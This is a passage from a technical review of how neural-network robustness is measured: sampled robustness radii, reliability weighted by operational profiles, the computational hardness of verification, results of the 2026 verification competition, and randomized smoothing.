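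The average radius reported for DenseNet121, a 121-layer network, falls from 64.31 to 61.75 as the tolerance rises from 0.15 to 0.20. True radii for the same images could not fall, because a ball that passes at the stricter tolerance also passes at the looser one. The drop must come from errors in the search, a different choice of images, or a misprint. Differences of a few units between networks are therefore weak evidence.

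The method's speed is less open to doubt. The table gives average running times in seconds for a single test and for ERAN.

| Network | Share below 0.0001 | Share below 0.001 | ERAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-layer convolutional network, MNIST | 2.68 | 0.55 | 3.03 |
| 7-layer fully connected network, CIFAR-10 | 5.87 | 0.51 | 529.89 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 40.07 | 3.34 | 2,971.37 |

ERAN does a harder task than sampling, because a positive result from ERAN covers every point in the ball. The running times show how much longer that proof takes. On ResNet18, sampling took 3.34 seconds, while ERAN took about 50 minutes. Sampling also worked on networks for full-sized photographs. On VGG19, an ImageNet network, one test at a tolerance of 0.001 took 49 seconds and a full search took about nine minutes.

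Huang and colleagues also asked whether the measure could reveal faults that don't show up in test accuracy. They trained a sound baseline network and four similar networks with deliberate faults on MNIST. All five had accuracies between 98.41% and 99.03%. The average 0.02-weakened radius was smaller than the baseline's in the overtrained network, the network without its pooling layer, and especially the network without normalization, a standard step that rescales the data. The network without pooling had the highest accuracy of the five. For the last network, they removed 90% of the images of the digit 5, which then had the smallest average radius of any digit.

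These results suggest that the share can reveal problems that accuracy alone does not, but the experiment had only one network of each kind, so some of the differences may be due to chance in training. The experiment also did not test whether the networks with smaller radii failed more often in use, or whether the robustness radius would have ranked them the same way.

The share can also describe the surroundings of a misclassified input, where every ball contains at least one error. For RegNetX, another image network, Huang and colleagues found that 4.18% of the misclassified test points lay in balls of radius 52.86 in which more than 99% of points were classified correctly. Adding random noise at those points would nearly always correct the mistake. They conclude that networks do not necessarily perform badly near their errors. That holds for this small minority, but the other 95.82% of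 errors did not meet the 99% threshold.

### Does uniform noise resemble real disturbances?

Huang and colleagues motivate their measure with raindrops on a lens and changes in lighting, but their experiments change each pixel independently. A raindrop changes a patch of neighbouring pixels together, and dimmer light darkens almost the whole image. In the linear example, independent noise of up to 143 levels per value causes an error one time in a thousand, but a brightness change that shifts every value by five levels towards the boundary causes one every time. A small misclassified share under uniform noise therefore does not show that a classifier will handle changes in lighting.

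Advocates of the measure can reply that this fault comes from the choice of noise, which the tester can change. The statistics require only independent samples, and Baluta and colleagues designed PROVERO to accept any distribution that a program can sample efficiently. A tester could apply simulated rain or shadows to images and count the errors in the same way.

Other researchers have already used natural variations instead of uniform noise. *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations* (2020) calculates each image's "neighbor accuracy", the share of its natural variations that the network labels correctly, and calls the image strong if that share is above a threshold and weak if it is below. It then trains a second classifier to recognize weak images from the network's internal features, so a system could flag a doubtful input as it arrives, without knowing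 the true label.

The reply is sound, but unlike a certificate, the measured share of misclassified perturbations holds only for the distribution the tester sampled. If the simulated rain is unrealistic, for example, the measured failure rate isn't a reliable estimate of the failure rate in real rain.

### The assumption behind the search

Halving the interval works only if larger balls have larger misclassified shares. Huang and colleagues say this is usually true but unproved, and exceptions are easy to construct. For example, an input with two coordinates might have all its errors in a thin ring between distances 1 and 1.01. The ball of radius 1.01 then has a misclassified share of 2.0%. The ball of radius 2 contains the same ring but much more correctly labelled space, so its share is only 0.5%. With a tolerance of 1%, a search between 0 and 4 would start at radius 2, find the share acceptable,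 and move outwards, so it would miss the ring.

Even then, the final answer would be a ball that had passed the test, so the result would be usable for that ball under that noise. It would be a mistake to assume that smaller balls had passed too. This limitation matters in 3,072 dimensions because almost every point drawn uniformly from an l_2 ball has a length within 1% of the radius, so a test at radius 2 provides hardly any direct evidence about changes of size 1. Testers can also check several smaller radii, though this takes more runs.

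For an input that the network misclassifies, the assumption usually fails at the start. Small balls around the input contain only errors, so the share of errors can only fall as the ball grows. Huang and colleagues therefore fix the radius in advance at such points instead of using the search.

### Failures too rare to sample

The smaller the failure share a tester wants to rule out, the more samples the test needs. The table below assumes 99.9% confidence, no failures, and about 0.4 milliseconds per sample, roughly the speed implied by the ResNet18 timings.

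| Misclassified share excluded | Samples needed | Time for one ball |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 688 | 0.3 seconds |
| 0.001 | 6,905 | 3 seconds |
| 0.000001 | 6.9 million | 46 minutes |
| 0.000000001 | 6.9 billion | 32 days |

A tolerance of 0.001 is too loose for many uses. A system that handles a million images a day, each with a random disturbance of the kind tested, could make 1,000 errors a day and still meet that tolerance. Plain sampling can verify a tolerance of one in a million for a few chosen images, but checking 10,000 test images one after another would take most of a year. Multilevel splitting can estimate much smaller shares, but it doesn't provide the guarantee that makes the simple test attractive.

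An attacker who follows the network's gradients can find perturbations that fail even when their share is tiny. Baluta and colleagues offer some evidence that the share is still informative about such attacks. They define "adversarial hardness" as the largest radius at which the share is still suitably low according to PROVERO, and report that it correlates strongly with the distances at which leading attacks succeed. They suggest using it to compare the robustness of two networks without depending on any particular attack.

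Such a correlation may hold among networks trained in the usual ways and fail for others. The linear example shows how it could fail if we add a second classifier, with one weight of 1 and the rest zero, and an input for which its total is 0.1. Its l_∞ robustness radius is 0.1, more than five times that of the classifier with 3,072 equal weights. But noise of up to 0.2 per coordinate makes it fail a quarter of the time, while the same noise almost never makes the first classifier fail. The radius ranks the second classifier higher, which is correct for adversarial perturbations, while the share ranks the first higher, which is correct for random noise. Baluta and colleagues caution that hardness is not the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and describe the two measures as complementary.

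## The case for weighting inputs by how often they occur

A system's reliability depends on how often it receives each kind of input, but neither the radius nor the misclassified share accounts for this. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, illustrates the point with a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults Adams recorded each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, whereas removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. On this view, the number of fragile test images is as poor a guide to reliability as the number of faults.

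### A rare weakness and a common one

Zhao and colleagues apply this idea to neural networks by dividing the possible inputs into m cells. The failure rate is then

λ = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + p_m s_m,

where p_i is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and s_i is the misclassified share of that cell. A classifier of traffic signs with only three cells shows how the sum works.

| Cell | Share of inputs in use | Misclassified share | Contribution to failure rate |
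|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 90% | 0.002 | 0.0018 |
| Rain | 9.99% | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Sign partly covered by snow | 0.01% | 0.5 | 0.00005 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.00195 |

The snow cell is 250 times as fragile as the daylight cell but accounts for less than 3% of failures. Eliminating all errors in snow would lower the failure rate by 0.00005, while halving the errors in daylight would lower it by 0.0009. A tester looking for the smallest radius would probably start with the snow cell. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) warn that such testing may focus on errors that will rarely occur in use, and propose searching for the likely ones.

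The sum counts all failures equally. If misreading a sign in snow is much more likely to kill someone than other errors, the owner needs a separate failure rate for dangerous errors.

### Estimating the sum from data

Zhao and colleagues demonstrate their method on a problem posed by Siemens Mobility, in which a network assigns one of two labels to each point in the unit square.

1. They choose cells small enough for all points in a cell to share a true label. The closest two data points with different labels are 0.004013 apart, so they use cells with sides of 0.004, which makes 62,500 cells.
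2. They estimate each cell's probability by kernel density estimation, which places a smooth hill over every data point and adds up the hills. The height at the centre of a cell, multiplied by the cell's area, gives its probability.
3. They run the network on random points in each cell and count the errors. A data point in the cell supplies the true label. If the cell contains data points with different labels, they set its share to 1. If it contains none, they take the network's own majority vote as the truth.
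4. They multiply, add up, and carry the uncertainty through. The variance of one cell's contribution is s²Var(p) + p²Var(s) + Var(p)Var(s), and the variance of the total is the sum over all cells.

The variance formula also shows where more data would help. Suppose a tester estimates the snow cell's share from 100 samples, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the cell's probability with a standard deviation of 0.0001. The uncertainty in the probability then adds 0.00005 to the standard deviation of the cell's contribution, while the uncertainty in the share adds almost nothing. Collecting more records of use would therefore help more than running the network on more snowy signs.

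The results for five data sets appear below. For the two image data sets, Zhao and colleagues used a compressed version of the data and only the most probable cells.

| Data | Test error | Average share, all cells equal | Share weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens problem | 0.0180 | 0.0030 | 0.0049 |
| Artificial, sparse data | 0.0800 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 |
| Artificial, dense data | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.0052 |
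| MNIST | 0.0235 | 0.1066 | 0.0365 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0853 | 0.2381 | 0.2344 |

Weighting inputs by how often they occur raises the estimate for the Siemens problem by 64%, because the most common inputs lie near the decision boundary. It cuts the estimate for MNIST by about two thirds.

However, the first three weighted estimates are suspiciously low. The method assumes that the data are a random sample of the inputs in use. If they are, the test error already estimates the failure rate, yet on the sparse data it is almost ten times the weighted estimate. Zhao and colleagues take low cell averages as a sign that these networks are robust, but the majority vote could also produce them. If a network mislabels an entire empty cell, the method treats the wrong label as true and records no errors there. This would lower the estimate most where data are scarce, and the gap between the estimate and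 the test error is widest for the sparse data and narrowest for the dense data.

The confidence bound is also too tight. For the Siemens problem, Zhao and colleagues put the failure rate below 0.004899 with 97.5% confidence, only 0.000008 above their estimate. Direct testing would need about 300 million labelled inputs to be that precise. They list the variance as 0.000004, which would put the bound at 0.0088, so the printed bound is right only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation. The formula also treats the cells as independent, but each hill in the density estimate is about 50 cells wide, so errors in neighbouring probabilities are positively correlated. They concede that independence is hard to justify.

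### Images, robots and a hospital tool

Dividing each of the 3,072 coordinates of a small colour image into 250 intervals would produce so many cells that their number would have more than 7,000 digits. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, a later paper from the same group, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) therefore replace the cells with balls around the images they have. They compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild an image from a short code. They then estimate how common each code is and weight the misclassified share of each image's ball by that estimate.

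| Network | Test error | Weighted estimate | Average distance to an error found by DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.0235 | 0.00047 | 0.198 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.0212 | 0.00018 | 0.514 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.0854 | 0.315 | 0.032 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.1628 | 0.097 | 0.337 |

Adversarial training cut the weighted estimate to about a third on both data sets, but it nearly doubled the test error on CIFAR-10. These estimates assume that disturbances are uniform noise within the ball.

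The MNIST figures are hard to accept as failure rates. For the ordinary network, the estimate is a fiftieth of the test error and 77 times lower than the 0.0365 in the earlier paper, which was for a network with the same training and test errors. One cause may be that the method counts frequency twice. Suppose that 90% of images in use are easy, with a 1% error rate, and 10% are hard, with a 10% error rate, so the failure rate is 1.9%. A random sample of 100 images contains about 90 easy and 10 hard ones, so a plain average gives 1.9%. If the tester also gives each easy image nine times the weight of a hard one, because easy images are nine times as common, the answer falls to 1.1%. Dong and colleagues also seem to have included the 60,000 training images, on which the network makes fewer errors, since they assessed 70,000 balls, the size of the whole MNIST set.

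Dong and colleagues also tested the method on robots. In a simulated water tank, an underwater vehicle had to recognise six objects, including a pipe and a docking cage. Adversarial training lowered its detector's mean average precision, a score for finding and labelling objects, from 0.917 to 0.854 on test images, but the estimated failure rate still fell. For a wheeled robot that had to recognise five traffic signs, the score dropped from 0.988 to 0.801 overall, and from 0.990 to 0.520 for the one-way sign. Dong and colleagues warn that adversarial training can make a system less reliable when it lowers accuracy this much. They sum up reliability as "generalisability × robustness", meaning that the network must classify a new input correctly and keep doing so when the input changes slightly.

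Dong and colleagues' last case is CORONET, a tool that helps hospitals decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. The estimate agreed with the result of 100,000 plain random samples. This supports the calculation under the assumed disturbances, but they did not compare the estimate with errors on patients.

### Turning many radii into one score

Researchers more often summarise a network by measuring the radius at each test image and combining the results without weights. Suppose network P has radii of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 at five test images, and network Q has a radius of 3 at all five.

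| Score | P | Q | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean radius | 4 | 3 | How many images have a small radius |
| Smallest radius | 1 | 3 | Every image except one |
| Share with a radius of at least 2 | 20% | 100% | How far each radius is from 2 |
| Share with a radius of at least 5 | 20% | 0% | How far each radius is from 5 |

P is better by the mean and by the threshold of 5, and Q is better by the other two scores. The smallest radius can also fall but never rise as a tester adds images, so testing a network more thoroughly can make it look worse.

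Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues argue in *Robustness Margin* that the share of inputs with a radius above a threshold depends on an expert's choice of threshold, and that a mean can misrepresent individual inputs when the radii vary widely. They propose choosing an acceptable share of exceptions, such as 5%, and reporting a margin, which is the radius that the other 95% of inputs reach. In their experiments, they needed at least 200 images to tell reliably which of two networks had the larger margin, or 100 if they assumed the radii follow a log-normal distribution. The margin does not show how small the radii of the remaining 5% are.

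It also leaves out misclassified inputs. If a network gets 16% of inputs wrong, a margin that covers 95% of the correctly classified inputs covers only about 80% of all inputs. Kielhöfer and colleagues deliberately leave open which inputs the score should cover, because the relevant inputs depend on the task and are usually unknown. The choice of inputs can matter more than the choice of score. If the image at which P has a radius of 16 represents 99% of the inputs in use, P's share of inputs with a radius of at least 2 rises from 20% to 99%.

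The standards do not settle how robustness scores relate to reliability. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) finds that one ISO draft treats robustness as part of reliability, while two other ISO documents treat reliability as part of robustness.

### Risk over a distribution of inputs

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, build the distribution into the definition. Their robustness risk is the probability that an input drawn from a distribution D has at least one error within a given distance. If the network has to give the input's true label throughout the ball, then

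robustness risk = P(the input is misclassified) + P(the input is correct but lies within that distance of the decision boundary).

When D is the operational profile, this quantity is at most one minus certified accuracy, so it is still a worst-case figure. Li and colleagues also define a version with a tolerance ε, which counts an input as a failure only if the misclassified share of its ball exceeds ε. They call a plot of the proportion of inputs that pass at each value of ε a cumulative robustness curve.

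In the traffic-sign example, if each input's ball has the same misclassified share as its cell, 99.99% of inputs pass at ε = 0.01 but only 9.99% pass at ε = 0.001. The same network can therefore look excellent or terrible depending on the tolerance chosen. Plotting the share of inputs that pass against ε is more useful, because the area above the curve between ε = 0 and ε = 1 equals the average misclassified share. Here that area is 0.00195, which matches the failure rate in the table.

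Li and colleagues draw their inputs from a probabilistic program, which generates new examples of a class by following learned rules about its structure. The examples can be realistic, but the user chooses which class to generate, so they don't show how often each class occurs in use. Li and colleagues also want to keep D away from the true boundaries between classes, whereas a camera in use will sometimes capture ambiguous objects.

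Huang (2026) gives a more abstract treatment in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*. The theory assigns every input an "escape energy", the smallest change that takes it to the decision boundary. If a norm measures the change and any path is allowed, this energy is the robustness radius. Huang studies how the vulnerable mass, the total probability of inputs whose escape energy is at or below a threshold, grows as the threshold rises. Two networks might each have 2% of inputs within 0.01 of the boundary, and so get the same score at that threshold, while one has 2.1% within 0.02 and the other has 40%.

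The theory also separates whether an error exists nearby from whether a particular attack can reach it. Huang describes its scope as "structural rather than algorithmic", so it describes robustness but doesn't give a procedure for measuring it. Vulnerable mass is not a failure rate, because random noise may almost never hit the nearby errors.

### Unknown and changing profiles

The main practical objection to all these methods is that developers seldom know the operational profile. They often collect equal numbers of examples of each class, as in CIFAR-10, which has 6,000 images of each. A profile estimated from such data does not reflect how often inputs occur in actual use.

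Zhao and colleagues reply that learning a profile requires only unlabelled records of use, which are comparatively easy to collect. The same records can be used to estimate how uncertain the profile is. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which concerns groups of language models, does this with the imprecise Dirichlet model. If m of M recorded inputs fall in a cell, the model's bounds on the cell's probability are m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s is a small number that sets the degree of caution. Suppose a log of 10,000 traffic signs contains one covered by snow. With s = 2, the snow cell's probability lies between 0.0001 and 0.0003, and the failure rate between 0.00195 and 0.00205. In this case the uncertainty hardly matters, provided that the log is representative.

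Density estimation is a weaker point. It needs far more data as the number of coordinates grows, and compression only partly solves the problem, because an autoencoder may blur a detail that causes errors and give safe and unsafe images nearly the same code. Zhao and colleagues suggest assessing only the most probable cells and assuming that the network always fails in the others. This is cautious, but if the assessed cells cover 99% of use, the estimated failure rate can never be below 1%.

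Testers can avoid density estimation by drawing inputs at random from the log and having people label them, since common kinds of input then appear in the right proportions. *DeepSample* (2024) takes this approach and studies how to select inputs so that fewer labels are needed. With plain random selection, people would have to label all 6,905 samples needed to rule out a failure rate of 0.001. If testers use perturbed copies instead, one label serves for thousands of copies, but a million copies of 100 images still cover only the neighbourhoods of those 100 images.

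Labels can be hard to obtain. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that makes a self-driving car brake. If the car brakes and nothing happens, the log doesn't show whether braking was necessary. They also find that when a log of failures doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed dangers, an assessment can be dangerously optimistic even if the assessor tries to be conservative.

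Profiles also change over time. *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (2023) warns that accuracy in operation can differ substantially from accuracy measured before release. If the traffic-sign system moves to a colder country where 1% of signs have snow on them, and daylight stays at 90%, its failure rate rises from 0.00195 to 0.0069. Dong and colleagues propose updating the profile while the system runs and watching for sudden changes. This works well when familiar inputs become more or less common, because the tester can multiply the shares already measured by the new probabilities. A new kind of sign has no measured share, so it requires new tests.

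### Attackers and the profile

An attacker can change the profile. Showing the system only snow-covered signs raises its failure rate to 50% without altering any pixels. Zhao responds that a reliability claim holds only for stated conditions of use, and that security needs a separate argument.

The two can be combined if attackers are only able to make small changes to ordinary inputs that they do not select. Let a be the fraction of inputs that attackers have altered, and C the certified accuracy at the largest change they can make, measured on representative inputs. Then

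failure rate ≤ (1 − a)λ + a(1 − C).

With λ = 0.00195, C = 60% and one altered input in a thousand, the failure rate is at most 0.00235. But the fraction of altered inputs, a, is not stable, because attackers who succeed are likely to try again. If they alter half of all inputs, the bound rises to about 0.20, and nearly all of it comes from the inputs without a certificate.

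## Whether the radius can be computed

An input may lack a certificate because an adversarial example lies nearby, or only because a proof would take too long to compute. Long proof times also make the exact radius hard to find for a deep network.

### Turning a logic problem into a network

Most networks that verification tools handle consist of ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes a weighted total z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z), so it passes on positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. The radius is hard to compute because these units can reproduce logical operations.

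3-SAT is a standard hard problem in logic. Given a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. A method runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for 3-SAT, and one exists only if P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

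Ladner and colleagues describe test problems in the 2026 verification competition that encode 3-SAT formulas in networks with one hidden layer. A slightly simplified version of the encoding works as follows.

1. Each variable becomes one input coordinate, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
2. Each clause becomes one ReLU unit. For the clause above, the unit computes ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃). This equals 1 if the assignment makes all three parts false, and 0 if it makes at least one part true.
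3. Each variable x also gets two units that together compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1). Between 0 and 1, this is the distance from x to the nearer end, so it penalises values that are neither true nor false.
4. The network adds everything up to a penalty V. It outputs label B if V is below 0.5, and label A otherwise.

If an assignment satisfies the formula, V is 0 at that assignment. If no assignment does, V is at least 1 at every point whose coordinates lie between 0 and 1. The bound holds because rounding the coordinates of any such point to 0 or 1 gives an assignment that violates some clause, and that clause's unit outputs 1 there. Moving back to the original point lowers this output by at most the distance moved in the clause's variables, and the units from step 3 add at least as much.

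The input whose coordinates are all 0.5 gets label A, and the l_∞ ball of radius 0.5 around it contains every assignment. If the formula has a solution, the ball contains a point with label B and the robustness radius is below 0.5. If the formula has no solution, the radius is above 0.5. A fast method for computing the radius would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gave the original argument that finding an adversarial example within a given distance is NP-complete, meaning that the problem is in NP and at least as hard as every other problem in NP. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repaired flaws in both halves of the proof and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer.

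Showing that the problem belongs to NP requires short evidence that an adversarial example exists. The example itself may be too long, because its coordinates could need very many digits. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, instead uses a list of which units are on and which are off. With that list fixed, the network is linear, so one can check in polynomial time whether a matching adversarial example exists by solving a set of linear inequalities.

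Verification is also hard on input regions other than the cube in the construction. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) prove in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that it is hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, on any input region that contains an open set. Every ball contains one, so choosing a smaller ball or another norm does not remove the difficulty.

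### Rough answers and other norms

In the construction above, a formula with 100 variables gives a radius of exactly 0.495 if it has a solution and more than 0.5 if it has none. An estimate with an error of 5% could not distinguish the two cases, so the construction does not show whether rough estimates are easy to compute.

For the l_1 norm they are not. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, a companion to their paper on the CLEVER score, consider methods that return a certified lower bound. They measure such a method by the ratio of the true radius to the bound. They prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can keep this ratio within

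(1 − o(1)) ln k

for every network with k neurons, where o(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as k grows. For scale, ln 10,000 is about 9.2. Under a stronger assumption about 3-SAT, the running time of any method that achieves this ratio must grow exponentially in some power of k.

The proof starts from set cover, the problem of covering a list of items with as few of the given sets as possible. The l_1 norm suits this proof because it adds up the changes to an input, much as set cover counts the sets used. The theorem does not apply to l_2 or l_∞, and Froese and colleagues note that it allows networks with any number of layers.

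Wurm's proof fails for the l_2 norm because the l_2 ball is round, and linear inequalities can describe only balls with flat sides, such as those in l_1 and l_∞. Wurm shows that for ReLU networks the l_2 problem is at least as hard as the other two, and suspects that it is much harder. The difference is probably small, though, because once the list of active units is fixed, finding the nearest adversarial example in l_2 is a convex quadratic program, which computers can also solve in polynomial time.

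Activation functions matter more. For networks with no nonlinear units, Wurm's results put the l_1 and l_∞ problems in P, as one would expect from the formula for linear classifiers. With smooth functions such as the sigmoid, a computer may not be able to determine exactly which of two output scores is larger.

All these results, including the PP-completeness result for ε-weakened robustness, concern the worst case. They show that if P ≠ NP, every fast method fails on some networks, but they don't show that those include trained networks. In the 2026 competition, four tools solved all 100 problems about networks built from logical formulas with up to 100 variables, yet no tool solved all the problems about trained CIFAR-100 classifiers. Hardness proofs are therefore a poor guide to which networks will be hard to verify in practice.

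### Closing in from both sides

Researchers usually trap the radius between an upper and a lower bound. A classifier with two input coordinates and two ReLU units is enough to show the steps. It keeps its label as long as the following lead is positive:

lead = 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

At the input (0, 0) the lead is 1, and the aim is to find the l_∞ radius there.

An attack gives the upper bound. Suppose a search finds the point (0.5, 0.6), where the lead is 1 − 1.1 − 0 = −0.1. The radius is then at most 0.6. After finding an error, a minimum-norm attack keeps searching for smaller changes that still alter the label.

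A relaxation gives the lower bound. If neither coordinate moves by more than R, each unit's total z lies between −2R and 2R. On that range, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 2R)/2, which joins the end points of its graph. Adding the lines for both units shows that their outputs sum to at most x₁ + 2R, which is at most 3R. The lead is therefore positive whenever R is below 1/3, so the radius is at least 0.333.

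The Fast-Lin method of Weng and colleagues does the same for deeper networks. Layer by layer, it computes the range of each unit's total input and, for every unit that could be either on or off, bounds the output with one straight line above and one below. The network's output then lies between two linear functions, and the dual norm gives their largest and smallest values in the ball, as in the formula for linear classifiers. Each uncertain unit adds some slack, which widens the ranges in the next layer, so the bounds tend to get looser with depth.

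Branch and bound removes the slack by splitting the problem into cases. The midpoint between 0.333 and 0.6 is 0.467. At that distance there are three cases:

- If x₁ + x₂ is negative, the first unit outputs 0 and the second at most 2R = 0.933.
- If x₁ + x₂ is positive and x₁ − x₂ is negative, the second unit outputs 0 and the first at most 0.933.
- If both are positive, the outputs add up to 2x₁, which is again at most 0.933.

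The lead is at least 0.067 in every case, so the radius is more than 0.467. At the next midpoint, 0.533, the case with both totals positive contains the point (0.533, 0), where the lead is −0.067, so the radius is less than 0.533. Further halving converges on the true radius, 0.5. Unlike the search for an ε-weakened radius, this search is always valid, because enlarging a ball never removes an error from it.

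The computation takes time mainly because of the number of cases: 30 uncertain units can have over a billion combinations of on and off. Tools avoid checking most of them by dropping a case as soon as its relaxation proves it safe. The first case above, for example, did not need to be split on the second unit. At distances far below the radius, the relaxation often proves safety without any splitting, and far above it an attack usually succeeds quickly. Distances close to the radius are the hardest to check, and a search for the exact value has to check them. If the tool runs out of time, neither bound moves and a gap remains between them.

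### The relaxation barrier

In the example, the line that joins the two end points is already the tightest upper bound that a convex relaxation of a single unit can use. Any method that relaxes each unit separately can therefore prove a radius of at most 1/3, although the true radius is 0.5.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, found a similar limit in trained networks. They used more than 22 years of processor time to solve the best relaxation of this kind, but it closed little of the gap between earlier lower bounds and the upper bounds given by attacks. Measurements by Weng and colleagues show that the gap can be large in a small MNIST network with two layers of 20 neurons each.

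| Method | Average l_∞ distance |
|---|---|
| Fast-Lin, certified lower bound | 0.0309 |
| Linear programming, certified lower bound | 0.0319 |
| Reluplex, exact | 0.0777 |
| Attack, upper bound | 0.0806 |

These figures are average distances to a randomly chosen wrong label over 100 images. The robustness radius depends on the nearest wrong label, so it would be smaller. Linear programming raised Fast-Lin's lower bound by only 3%, while the exact distance was two and a half times as large. The distance found by the attack was within 4% of the exact value, but it was 19% too high for a network with three such layers.

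A larger comparison from the 2026 competition gives a similar result. The best tools settled all 1,080 questions about boxes of inputs to small sentence classifiers, finding 418 boxes safe and 662 unsafe. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool in the same competition, runs a standard attack and then a relaxation, without splitting into cases. Its attack found errors in all 662 unsafe boxes, but its relaxation proved only 161 of the 418 safe boxes safe. So in small networks, the true radius probably tends to be closer to the attack's figure than to the relaxation's.

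That tendency does not hold for every network. The competition's SoundnessBench problems include errors placed where they are hard to find with standard attacks. SuperSimple found none, while the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, found 45. α,β-CROWN overcomes the relaxation barrier by splitting cases and adding constraints, called cutting planes, that tighten its bounds.

### What the tools could do in 2026

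*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), lists seven tools, and the 2026 report lists thirteen. α,β-CROWN won in both years. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. The table gives the best tool's result on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input coordinates | Average time limit | Solved |
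|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 100% |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 30 seconds | 84% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 80% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 89% |
| VGG16, full-sized photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes | 100% |

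The VGG16 result is less impressive than it looks, because that benchmark has only 18 questions and some of them allow a change to just one pixel. A change that small can't switch most units on or off, so the verifier has few cases to split. The difficulty of verification depends more on how many units could be either on or off than on how many parameters the network has.

The team that proposed the CIFAR-100 benchmark made it harder by removing images that a basic relaxation could verify, so the 80% is not the share of ordinary images that a tool can handle. However, each question concerns a single fixed distance, so solving it gives one bound on the radius. Finding the radius itself would take several more questions of increasing difficulty.

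The radius is still almost impossible to compute for some kinds of network. Binary networks, whose weights or signals take only the values 1 and −1, can run on cheap hardware. In 45 questions about binary networks that read traffic signs, α,β-CROWN found 36 errors, but no tool proved any image safe.

One benchmark shows how long certification can take, even on networks trained specifically to be easy to certify. Its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The tool failed to finish on 2,994 of the 60,000 questions, or 5%, and those runs alone add up to almost 35 days of running time. Ladner and colleagues chose 60 of the questions for the competition, deliberately overrepresenting slow ones. The best tool solved 38 of them, taking an average of at most six minutes each.

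### Mistaken proofs and rounding

Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked incorrect. Many of these answers were faulty counterexamples rather than false proofs. Agate gave 955 of the incorrect answers, which its author attributes to a late bug that garbled the counterexamples it had found. α,β-CROWN gave one, on SoundnessBench, a benchmark that its own team had proposed. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, although its developers produced it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

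Mistakes by verification tools can also go unnoticed. On 200 questions about vision transformers, a type of image network, a tool called ACT reported every case safe, whereas α,β-CROWN proved only 123 safe. The benchmark's proposers had removed the images for which an attack found an error, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose tools that wrongly report cases as safe. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks, so its perfect score needs independent confirmation. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs of safety that others could check.

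Rounding can invalidate a proof even if the tool has no bugs. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which most networks use, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 if the computer adds first and 1 if it subtracts first. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) exploited such rounding errors to build networks whose actual robustness differed radically from the value an exact verifier computed. They could also hide a backdoor in a network so that the verifier missed it. Adding tiny random changes to the weights stopped their attack, but they expected that others were possible.

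In ordinary networks, rounding matters only very close to the decision boundary, but it still makes the last digits of an "exact" radius depend on the computer. The competition's rules therefore give a tool full points for an adversarial example that works only when the organisers allow an error of up to 0.0001 in the network's output. The organisers do not penalise another tool for having proved the same ball safe, so opposite answers can both score. PyRAT, which came third, is designed to account for rounding on ordinary processors, though its developers don't claim this for graphics processors.

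### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, the vote over noisy copies described earlier, only needs to run the network, so it avoids the search through cases. The smoothed classifier's l_2 radius is at least σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A), where p_A is the winning label's probability.

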